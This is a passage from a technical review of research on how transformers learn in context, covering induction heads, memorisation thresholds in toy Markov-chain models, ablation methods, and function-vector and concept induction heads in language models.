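$$P(k\mid s)\propto p_k(s_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n}T_k(s_i\mid s_{i-1}),\qquad P(s_{n+1}\mid s)=\sum_k P(k\mid s)\,T_k(s_{n+1}\mid s_n)$$

Here $T_k$ is the transition table of chain $k$, and $p_k$ is the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state. The four transitions have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729 under the sticky chain and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009 under the switching chain. The sticky chain is 81 times as probable, so it gets 98.8% of the weight, and the predicted probability of B is 0.89.

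If the sequence comes from the sticky chain, the correct probability is 0.9. Identification almost reaches this after four transitions, while pair counting would typically need about 78 transitions out of B to reach 0.89. Identification by states cannot distinguish the chains, because both spend half their time in each state, so it gives them equal weight and predicts B with a probability of 0.5.

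Suppose the sequence comes from a new chain, which stays in A with probability 0.9 but leaves B with probability 0.9. Most of its transitions are from A to A, which fit the sticky chain, so identification by pairs predicts B after B with probability 0.9, although the correct value is 0.1. A longer sequence makes this error worse, because the evidence for the sticky chain keeps growing. Pair counting slowly approaches the correct value.

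### The circuit behind each strategy

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the vector passed along each connection between components with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed.

For state counting, the first attention layer attends almost equally to every position. Its output is an average that represents how often each state occurs, and the first MLP turns this average into logits. The current state has hardly any effect. For identification by states, the model computes the same average, but the two MLPs combine it with the current state to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

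Pair counting uses the induction circuit, and the circuit's shares of attention equal the pair frequencies. In these models, much of the information also passes through the first MLP, although an induction circuit can work without an MLP.

Identification by pairs also begins with a previous-token head, but the second attention layer does not look for matches. The first MLP converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP, written $\psi$, combines the average with the current state to produce the prediction:

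$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad P(s_{n+1}\mid s)=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector because it indicates which chain the model is processing. Memorising models can also have a previous-token head, so finding one is not enough to show that a model has an induction circuit.

The first MLP is essential because it is nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were the sum of one vector for the first state in a pair and another for the second, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the sticky and switching chains would produce the same task vector in a long sequence. A nonlinear function can give AA and BB one vector and AB and BA another, so that the average reflects how often the chain stays in the same state.

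The researchers tested this account by taking the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it into the model while it processed a sequence from another. The model then predicted using the transition probabilities of the chain that had supplied the vector. They also trained simple decoders on the task vectors. The decoders recovered the stored chains' transition probabilities better than they recovered the transition frequencies observed in the sequence, which suggests that the model looks up a chain instead of computing its transitions from the sequence.

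### Two thresholds and the window between them

Every model starts with state counting. What follows depends on the number of chains in the training data.

| Number of chains, $K$ | Order of strategies during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | State counting, identification by states, identification by pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | State counting, pair counting, identification by pairs |
| Above about 7,000 | State counting, pair counting |

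In the middle range, the model suddenly learns to predict new chains, then later loses this ability as it memorises the training chains. Gibson and colleagues interpret this as a form of overfitting, because the loss on the training chains keeps falling.

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between induction and memorisation. An induction circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the value of $K$, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. If a model can already identify the training chains, an induction circuit would improve its predictions only a little, so the circuit receives a weak training signal. The model can therefore keep whichever circuit forms first, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

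Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers slowed learning only in the part of the first layer that attends to the previous state, the threshold roughly doubled. This experiment is especially informative because it left the architecture and the data unchanged. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The researchers also trained 64 models near the threshold that differed only in their random initialisation. Some formed an induction circuit early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

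The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. Its value is an extrapolation, because a model that still generalises at the end of an experiment might have memorised later. The time from the start of pair counting to its replacement grew approximately as

$$\Delta t\propto(7000-K)^{-2}$$

By this formula, the window is four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and 36 times as long for 6,000. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains each model had memorised gives a limit of about 5,000. The two estimates agree only roughly, but they are independent enough to make a limit of around this size plausible.

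Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model of the identification circuit to find out which component sets the limit. Removing a hidden layer from its second MLP lowered the limit by a factor of ten, while adding one to its first MLP made almost no difference. The limit therefore comes mainly from retrieving the right transition probabilities, not from recognising the chain.

Unexpectedly, the simplified model could also predict new chains nearly as well as pair counting does if it had many training chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole ten-by-ten table. It did this without an induction head, so good performance on new chains shows that a model has learned to generalise from context, but not that it does so through induction.

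### Why induction heads form abruptly

The shift from state counting to pair counting resembles the phase change in language models. A simple reason for the suddenness is that the circuit's two heads are useful mainly together. Attending to the previous token achieves little until a later head uses the result, and without that result the later head has nothing precise to match.

Let $\delta$ be the strength of attention to the previous token and $\beta$ the strength of matching in the second layer. If the reduction in loss is proportional to $\beta\delta$, then training increases each at a rate proportional to the other. Suppose both start at 0.01 and grow by a factor of $e$ every 1,000 steps. They reach 0.5 after 3,900 steps and 1 after 4,600, so half of the increase happens in the last 15% of those steps.

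Softmax makes the change even sharper. In a text of 256 positions with one match, the matching position gets only 3% of the attention when its match score is 2, 37% when the score is 5, and 92% when it is 8.

This argument doesn't rule out negative values of $\beta$ and $\delta$, because the product $\beta\delta$ is also positive when both are negative. A model with negative values would attend away from the previous token and from matches. Gibson and colleagues found two weak regularities in the data that push training towards positive values. Averaged over all possible chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one that came just before the current state, which favours positive $\delta$. A state that often follows the current one also tends to have slightly more copies of the current state before it, which favours positive $\beta$.

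To test this, they randomly replaced the second-to-last state of each training sequence, which removes the first regularity. As their theory predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for a task with pairs of items and labels. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training can change the weights of their two-layer model in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, three of these became large. One controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, another how strongly the final item matches what the labels have retrieved, and the third how strongly the output uses the retrieved label. These three correspond to the subcircuits that Singh, Moskovitz and Saxe had identified. When Muşat and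 colleagues trained only these three parameters, learning followed almost the same course and was slightly faster.

The parameters also emerge in a fixed order, starting at the output. Before the model has learned where to attend, the second layer returns an average over all the items and labels in the context. This average includes the correct label, so using it lowers the loss. The model then learns to match the final item, because even untrained attention adds a weak trace of each item to its label. Once matching works, the training signal for attending to the right item is strong, and this last parameter grows quickly.

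These theories all predict that longer contexts delay induction heads, but by different amounts. With ten times as many pairs in the context, the proof by Muşat and colleagues implies a delay about 100 times as long. Nguyen and Reddy predict a factor of 10 for their task, and the formula that Gibson and colleagues derive for sequences of fixed length gives about 7. The studies use different tasks and simplifications; the proof, for example, assumes that all weights start at zero and that the question always concerns the last pair. Gibson and colleagues also found that more elaborate optimisers and position encodings have effects that their theory doesn't cover, so none of these rates is a reliable guide to when a language model will form induction heads.

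### Learning speed and the data

Nguyen and Reddy developed the idea of a race into a quantitative theory. They treat the model's logit as the sum of a contribution from an MLP, which memorises labels, and a contribution from an attention head, which finds them in the context. Let $w$ be the strength of the head's effect on the logit and $\beta$ the strength of its matching. Early in training, with $N$ items in the context,

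$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,we^{\beta}$$

The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still assigns to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a quantity between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. At first $c_1$ is about 0.5. As the MLP memorises, $c_1$ falls towards zero, which slows the changes that both equations describe. If the MLP finishes memorising before the head becomes useful, the head stops developing.

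In separate experiments, the time an MLP took to memorise $K$ items grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The time to learn to use context grows in proportion to the context length $N$. Setting the two equal gives a threshold for $K$ proportional to $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Limited memory cannot explain the threshold in this case, because the threshold was near 10,000 items and the MLP could memorise 50,000.

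The same reasoning accounts for the properties of data that Chan and colleagues had found. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a two-layer model that first memorises common pairs of tokens. Let $f_r$ be the share of questions about rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of questions about common tokens in which the usual answer is wrong. Memory then solves a fraction $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ of the questions, and the induction circuit gets a training signal only from the rest:

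$$1-(1-f_r)(1-f_v)=f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

If 10% of the questions concern rare tokens and 5% of the others have an unusual answer, the induction circuit receives 14.5% of the signal it would get without memorisation. More rare tokens or more unusual answers would increase that share. Burstiness also strengthens the signal, by a factor of about $b$ if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context.

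Nguyen and Reddy also explain why context use can fade. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, and in their model, once the head works, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal L\approx c_3e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $c_3$ falls as the MLP memorises more. At $w=5$, the factor $e^{-w}$ makes the pressure to memorise about 150 times weaker, so memorisation continues only very slowly. But as it does, a strong head becomes less useful and its cost stays the same. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value of $w$ that minimises the loss is 5.2 when $c_3=1$ and 0.57 when $c_3=0.001$.

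Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and context use persists. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, context use faded only when the penalty was heavier on the attention head than on the MLP. They acknowledge that the effects of a uniform penalty are hard to separate in more complex models, so this may not fully explain what Singh and colleagues observed.

### Fit, complexity and cooperation

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the contest without reference to circuits. They borrow an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best adaptation possible under given constraints. On their account, a model's output is a weighted average of a memorising prediction and a generalising one. The weights depend on how well each strategy fits the training data and how complex it is:

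$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})}=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\Delta C(K)$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the loss on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much complexity it adds. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly evidence accumulates. Early in training, the added complexity outweighs the lower loss and the model generalises, but with more training the lower loss outweighs the complexity and the model memorises.

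For example, if $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\Delta L=0.1$ and $\Delta C=20$, the two strategies have equal weight after (20/0.1)² = 40,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks raises $\Delta C$ to 40 and lowers $\Delta L$ to 0.08, the crossover comes after 250,000 steps, more than six times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the time before context use fades grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last points they observed deviated from the predicted curve.

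With three constants fitted per setting, the formula closely matched model outputs throughout training on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. It is also consistent with the finding that models with wider MLPs memorise more, because the estimated penalty on complexity falls as width increases.

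The formula describes typical behaviour well but explains less than the race does. It depends only on training time and the number of tasks, so it cannot explain why two models trained identically from different initial weights end up with opposite strategies. The race can explain this, and it also correctly predicts what happens when researchers slow down one circuit. However, the race theories cover particular architectures and tasks, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues apply the same formula to three settings. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide to how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement.

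The accounts also differ on whether generalisation can last. Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, though they allow that the crossover could be delayed indefinitely if the two strategies made nearly the same predictions. Gibson and colleagues infer an upper limit from the capacity of the second MLP. Both could be right in their own settings, and longer training runs near the proposed limit would help settle the question.

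Strategies can help each other as well as compete, and *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) captures both effects in a small mathematical model. In its experiments, a slower strategy based on the weights normally replaced context use in the long run, but context use persisted when the example in the context matched the item in the question. How long context use lasts therefore depends on details of the data as well as on the number of tasks.

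Induction circuits can also cooperate and compete. A three-layer model with one head per layer can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 share a previous-token head, so training one can help the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs those layers for different purposes and competes with both. In 2026 experiments, Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determine which circuit forms, sometimes in unexpected ways. For example, a large initial weight in one circuit can help another by holding back a third.

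### What may not transfer to natural text

In these experiments, a sequence comes either from a chain in the training set or from a new one. Ordinary text can't be divided this way, because a new article mixes familiar grammar and facts with unfamiliar names. Nguyen and Reddy caution that memorising and generalising are hard to separate in more natural tasks. A language model can also use both memory and context, predicting "New York" from memory and "Branquill" from the context.

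Fading context use is probably the finding that transfers least directly to language models. It occurs when a model can eventually answer nearly every training question from memory, but documents keep introducing names and combinations that no model has stored. In Musat and colleagues' terms, the share of rare tokens never falls to zero. The language models that Olsson and colleagues studied kept most of their token-loss difference until the end of training. Context use could still fade in narrower cases, such as when a phrase is so common in the training data that the model no longer needs the copy in the prompt.

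The numerical thresholds do not carry over to text either. The limits of 94 and 7,000 chains apply to a two-layer model with vectors of 64 numbers and a vocabulary of ten states, and there is no obvious way to count the "chains" in a body of text. A model can predict a simple Markov chain using only pairs of neighbouring states, whereas text depends on longer and looser patterns. Gibson and colleagues expect deeper models trained on such data to pass through a longer series of strategies, each using longer patterns than the last.

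## Switching off parts of trained models

In the experiments so far, researchers trained new models after changing the data, the loss or the architecture. They can also study what an already trained model relies on through ablation, which means disabling some of its attention heads and measuring which abilities get worse.

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and their pitfalls

The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Let $h(x)$ be the output on a text $x$ and $\bar h$ the head's average output over many texts:

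$$h(x)=\bar h+\bigl(h(x)-\bar h\bigr)$$

Zeroing a head's output $h(x)$ removes both its mean $\bar h$ and the part that depends on the text. Training has adapted the later layers to the constant term $\bar h$, so removing it can disrupt them even when the head contributes nothing useful on this text. Mean ablation replaces $h(x)$ with $\bar h$, which removes only the part that depends on the text.

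Replacing a head's output with its average gives results that depend on the texts averaged over. If they are all prompts for one task, such as naming capital cities, the average still contains whatever the head encodes about that task. Averaging over many tasks, or over ordinary documents, largely avoids this.

Ablation can miss a head's contribution if another head does the same job. Suppose the correct token starts 3 logits behind a rival, and two heads each add 4 to the correct token's logit. The correct token leads by 5 with both heads and by 1 with either head alone, but trails by 3 with neither. Removing one head therefore doesn't change accuracy. The loss does rise, because the correct token's share of the two tokens' combined probability falls from 0.99 to 0.73. Later heads that compensate for a removed head hide its contribution in a similar way, and McDougall and colleagues measured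 this compensation in GPT-2 Small.

If a head does something besides copying, a researcher may make the opposite error and attribute all of the damage from switching it off to the loss of copying.

Small experiments in *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) show why a single ablation is hard to interpret. All eight models tested had an induction head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, removing only that head hurt copying clearly more than removing random heads did. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not statistically significant, possibly because other heads could do the same job.

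Removing the MLP in the same layer often reduced copying as much as removing the induction head. In Pythia-70M, it lowered the copying measure by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the induction head. This doesn't show that the MLP does the copying, because ablation shows that an ability depends on a component but not what the component does. Many later computations may depend on the MLP's output.

Testing an ability that should survive the removal helps show whether the damage is specific. In Pythia-160M, removing the top induction head damaged copying but barely changed the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings, so the copying loss wasn't part of a general breakdown.

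### Removing induction heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, at many points in training, and measured how much each one reduced the token-loss difference. In small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from context came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence.

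In small models with MLPs, the ablations clearly showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. In an attention-only model, the benefit from context is essentially a sum of contributions from individual heads. In a model with MLPs, it can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. If an MLP transforms what a head has retrieved, removing the head also removes the effect of that transformation, so the drop in performance cannot be attributed to copying alone.

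Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied partly on examples of heads that passed the test on repeated random tokens but also seemed to do more abstract matching. One head, which helped with translation, attended to the earlier word in another language that corresponded to the next word. Another worked on a labelling task that depended on categories of words, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions.

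The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, so it barely meets the copying half of the definition of an induction head. The low score is understandable, because to translate a word the model has to raise the logit of its counterpart, not of the word the head attends to. The two examples make it plausible that one head can support both literal and looser matching. Without ablations, they don't show how much the model's translation or labelling depended on these heads.

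### Extracting and testing a function vector

Looser matching is one possible explanation for how models solve tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed another explanation, that the model condenses the examples into a compact representation of the task. Todd and colleagues' name for this representation is a function vector. It resembles the task vector that Gibson and colleagues' small models use to identify which Markov chain they are processing.

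Yin and Steinhardt used Todd and colleagues' procedure to find the heads that carry this representation. For a task $t$, they first computed a head's average output $\bar a^{\,t}$ over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing and China with Athens. Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the head's output with $\bar a^{\,t}$, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

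$$S_{FV}=P(y\mid\tilde p,\ a:=\bar a^{\,t})-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

For example, if the probability of "Cairo" after "Egypt" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The head's function-vector score is the average of these scores over prompts and tasks.

This intervention adds information that the shuffled examples do not supply. The head is unlikely to be passing on the answer "Cairo" itself, because that word isn't in the prompt and the average output comes from many prompts with different countries. The average can still encode the instruction to name a capital.

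Yin and Steinhardt built the function vector by adding up the average outputs of the 2% of heads with the highest scores. They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network while the model processed a shuffled prompt. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, but it worked less well in Pythia-2.8B. For comparison, they tested vectors built from random heads.

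### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt then compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2) with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt. The test tasks ranged from choosing the first of five listed items to translating English into German.

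The strongest function-vector heads generally lie slightly deeper in the network than the strongest induction heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score share no heads, and in the other five the overlap is 5–15%. The lack of overlap is weak evidence in the smallest models, because 2% of Pythia-70M's 48 heads is a single head.

Few heads rank at the top for both induction and function-vector scores, but the two scores are correlated. In most models, a top function-vector head typically ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the 10% of heads with the highest induction scores therefore tends to remove many function-vector heads too.

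Their first ablations did not account for this. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. As more heads were removed, the two results converged.

They then repeated the experiment with an exclusion control. When removing either induction heads or function-vector heads, they left the top 2% of the other type in place.

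| Heads removed | Heads protected | Few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Top 2% of function-vector heads | About the same as after removing random heads |
| Function-vector heads | Top 2% of induction heads | Much lower |

The two kinds of head had similar effects in Pythia-70M, but the gap between them widened with model size. The general pattern was the same whether Yin and Steinhardt replaced a head's output with its mean, with zeros or with another head's output.

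This is good evidence that few-shot accuracy in the larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, but the method of choosing the heads favours that result. A function-vector score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas an induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Testing on different tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because only the function-vector heads were chosen for their effect on few-shot answers.

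The exclusion control is also incomplete because it protects only the top 2% of heads, while the largest ablations remove 20%. The removed heads must therefore include some with moderately high scores of both kinds. If anything, this should make removing induction heads look more harmful than the loss of copying alone would justify, so the small effect that remained in larger models is more convincing than a large one would have been.

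### Why the token-loss difference gives another answer

Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary documents, using the same exclusion control. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had a significantly different effect from removing random heads.

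Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) help explain this result in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* by measuring the damage at each position in a text. They removed 9% of the heads in each of three models with about 3 billion weights. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads was large early in the text and then mostly levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

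Equal damage at both positions leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, as in this example with invented losses in nats.

| Ablation | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| Function-vector heads (hypothetical) | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Induction heads (hypothetical) | 3.25 | 2.95 | 0.30 |

In this example, removing function-vector heads worsens prediction more at both positions, but only removing induction heads lowers the token-loss difference. Kapl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ordinary model they tested. Removing function-vector heads worsened prediction more than removing induction heads did, even for later tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

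The token-loss difference favours copying, because copying helps more as a text gets longer, and it is a poor measure of how much a component contributes to prediction overall. The difference declined during training in all the models Kapl and colleagues studied, even as few-shot performance rose, because early-token predictions improved more than later ones.

### The case for induction heads in few-shot tasks

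By contrast, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores substantially reduced performance on language tasks and abstract pattern recognition, according to summaries in later papers.

This conflicts more with Yin and Steinhardt's interpretation than with their data. They also found that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but most of that effect disappeared when they excluded the best function-vector heads from the removal. They argue that some of the damage earlier studies attributed to the loss of copying came from removing heads that perform both roles.

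The argument is persuasive for the tasks and models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, but it may not apply to every earlier experiment. Induction heads could contribute more to abstract pattern recognition, where the answer often depends on repeating a sequence, than to translation or factual questions. Applying the exclusion control to Crosbie and Shutova's tasks would test this.

The same question applies to a result for speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of speech and text. The model represents speech as tokens that each cover 25 milliseconds. It was given a written sentence and a recording of it, and then had to speak a new sentence. It did clearly better with one example than with none, even when the two sentences shared no words.

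Pouw and colleagues identified the 50 heads with the strongest prefix matching on speech tokens and the 50 strongest on text tokens. The two groups shared 25 heads. Zeroing either group substantially reduced performance, while zeroing 50 random heads had only a small effect. Zeroing just the 25 speech-specific heads also caused a large drop. Zeroing the 25 text-specific heads had a smaller effect, which makes sense for a task whose output is speech.

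Pouw and colleagues write in their abstract that the ablation "completely removes" the ability, but in their results section they describe a substantial drop, which seems the safer reading. They did not control for function-vector heads, so some of the damage could come from ablating heads that encode the task of reading a sentence aloud. They also used zero ablation, which can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to copying, though their comparison with random heads makes this less likely to explain the whole effect.

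Their other findings are consistent with matching playing a role. Performance improved when the example and the new sentence shared words, but not when they were related only in meaning. Fast speech in the example made performance worse. Pouw and colleagues suggest that slower speech contains more repeated tokens, which gives induction heads more opportunities to find a match, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

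### Induction heads that change role

The correlation between the two scores may come from training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads of the seven Pythia models across eight snapshots each. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Strong function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and kept strengthening until the end of training.

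Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Their induction scores rose early, along with those of heads that remained induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt observed no function-vector heads turning into induction heads.

One of the two proposed explanations is that a head first learns induction, a simple mechanism, then replaces it with a more effective one. This explains the order and direction of the change, but not why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

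Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction but also use their attention for something else, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially reduces few-shot accuracy.

They suggested testing the stepping-stone idea by suppressing induction heads during training. HAPAX comes close to such a test, and its models formed function-vector heads despite having hardly any strong induction heads. A strong induction stage therefore doesn't seem necessary, even if heads in ordinary models often go through one. In the Pythia data, few-shot accuracy began its early rise at about the time induction heads appeared, but there are too few snapshots to show whether the rise depended on them.

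### Copying tokens and copying whole words

Induction scores based on random tokens measure only the copying of individual tokens, but models may also copy larger units. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched for heads that copy such units in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

A model may split the word "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues placed such a word after a series of random tokens, then repeated the whole sequence up to and including the word's first token. In a second prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They took one head's output just before the repeated "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same position in the second. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

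The head produced this output before the model processed the repeated "w", so if the output makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call heads with a large effect "concept induction heads". When they ran the same test with random tokens instead of a word, the largest effects on the token after next were at most a third as large, so these heads do not just copy several arbitrary tokens at once.

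To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The rankings of token and concept heads had few top heads in common, and the scores were uncorrelated. Their attention patterns also differed. When a model was about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads attended to "ane". By the last token of a word, a model has usually combined the tokens into a representation of the whole word.

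Feucht and colleagues then used mean ablation on each kind of head. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Large drop | Little effect |
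| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The last row is a clear case of redundancy. A model can copy an English word either token by token or as a unit, so an experiment that removed only token heads and tested only English words would wrongly suggest that these heads play no part in copying.

With 32 token induction heads removed, about 3% of its attention heads, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase complete sentences it was asked to copy, keeping the meaning but using slightly different words in a different order. Llama-3-8B, also with token induction heads removed, rewrote a short program with a loop as a more compact expression that did the same thing. Without token copying, both models could still convey what the text meant but could not reproduce it exactly.

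The contrast between the two kinds of head was similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads had less clear effects. The contrast was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with tasks that depend on meaning.

### What concept heads and function-vector heads carry

Concept heads seem to represent meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted the outputs of its top concept heads into its run on a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then often gave the Chinese word for the concept in the Spanish prompt, such as "child".

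Function-vector heads had the opposite effect. Inserting their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt made the model answer in English, but it still translated the German word. This is strong evidence that concept heads carry the content and function-vector heads carry the task.

In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head, so the two groups overlap. If Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion control leaves the top function-vector heads on, it can also leave on a head that copies concepts. Their result therefore shows that few-shot accuracy depends little on heads that only copy tokens, but it doesn't rule out an important role for induction over larger units.

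This partly supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that looser matching makes induction useful beyond literal repetition. However, the heads responsible are mostly not the ones that score highest on repeated random tokens, so counting heads with high prefix-matching scores could miss much of this copying. Removing those heads could also leave it intact.

### Models with repeated layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model's layers are built. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle four, with the copies then trained independently. The looped model had 28 separate layers and ran a block of eight of them twice in each forward pass, making it equivalent to 36 layers.

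Growing a model also multiplies its induction heads. The 12 strongest induction heads in the final model descended from only four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of those four were already strong before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from them.

Kapl and colleagues then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, using Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion control. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Duplicate heads could make the grown model more resistant to ablation if one copy replaced another, but high-scoring copies rank close together, so the experiment would tend to remove them together.

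Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models. This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's main result, but the study also shows that model size does not determine how important induction heads are.

The grown and looped models' predictions also improved more from early to late tokens, but partly because their early predictions were worse. The grown model matched the ordinary model at about token 1,000 and did better after that. The looped model, which had fewer weights, remained worse throughout. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the grown model was about seven percentage points ahead with eight examples, while the looped model's advantage had almost disappeared.

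Separate experiments used images of handwritten characters to test whether models answer from context or from memory. When either could provide the answer, grown and looped models kept more of their ability to use context than an ordinary 12-layer model, and stored fewer fixed labels. The grown model performed much like the four-layer model it was grown from, so its greater use of context may come from starting with few layers as well as from duplicating heads.

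Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so some of the differences between designs could be due to chance. The effect of removing function-vector heads, compared with the ordinary model, also varied across the three model sizes they tested.

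## When the prompt contradicts what was learned in training

Researchers can also write a prompt that contradicts the model's stored statistics, which, unlike ablation, leaves the model unchanged. If a prompt contains "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and then asks for the capital, a correct answer could come from either the prompt or the stored statistics. If the sentence names London instead, the two sources lead to different answers, and the output shows which had the stronger influence.

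The output does not show how strong each source was. Let $R$ be the amount by which the prompt favours "London" in the logits, and $P$ the amount by which stored statistics favour "Warsaw". The model answers "London" whenever

$$R-P>0$$

This holds for $R=5$ and $P=4.9$, and also for $R=1$ and $P=0$. A model that never learned Poland's capital can therefore appear to follow the prompt very closely. To rule this out, researchers also need to ask for the capital without the false sentence.

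### One sentiment prompt with four sets of labels

Most experiments on this conflict use few-shot classification. For example, a prompt might contain labelled film reviews, including "A joy to watch" and "Two wasted hours", and the model has to label "Funny and moving".

| Labels in the prompt | "A joy to watch" | "Two wasted hours" | Answer from stored meaning | Answer from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
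| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | positive | no consistent answer |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | none | foo |

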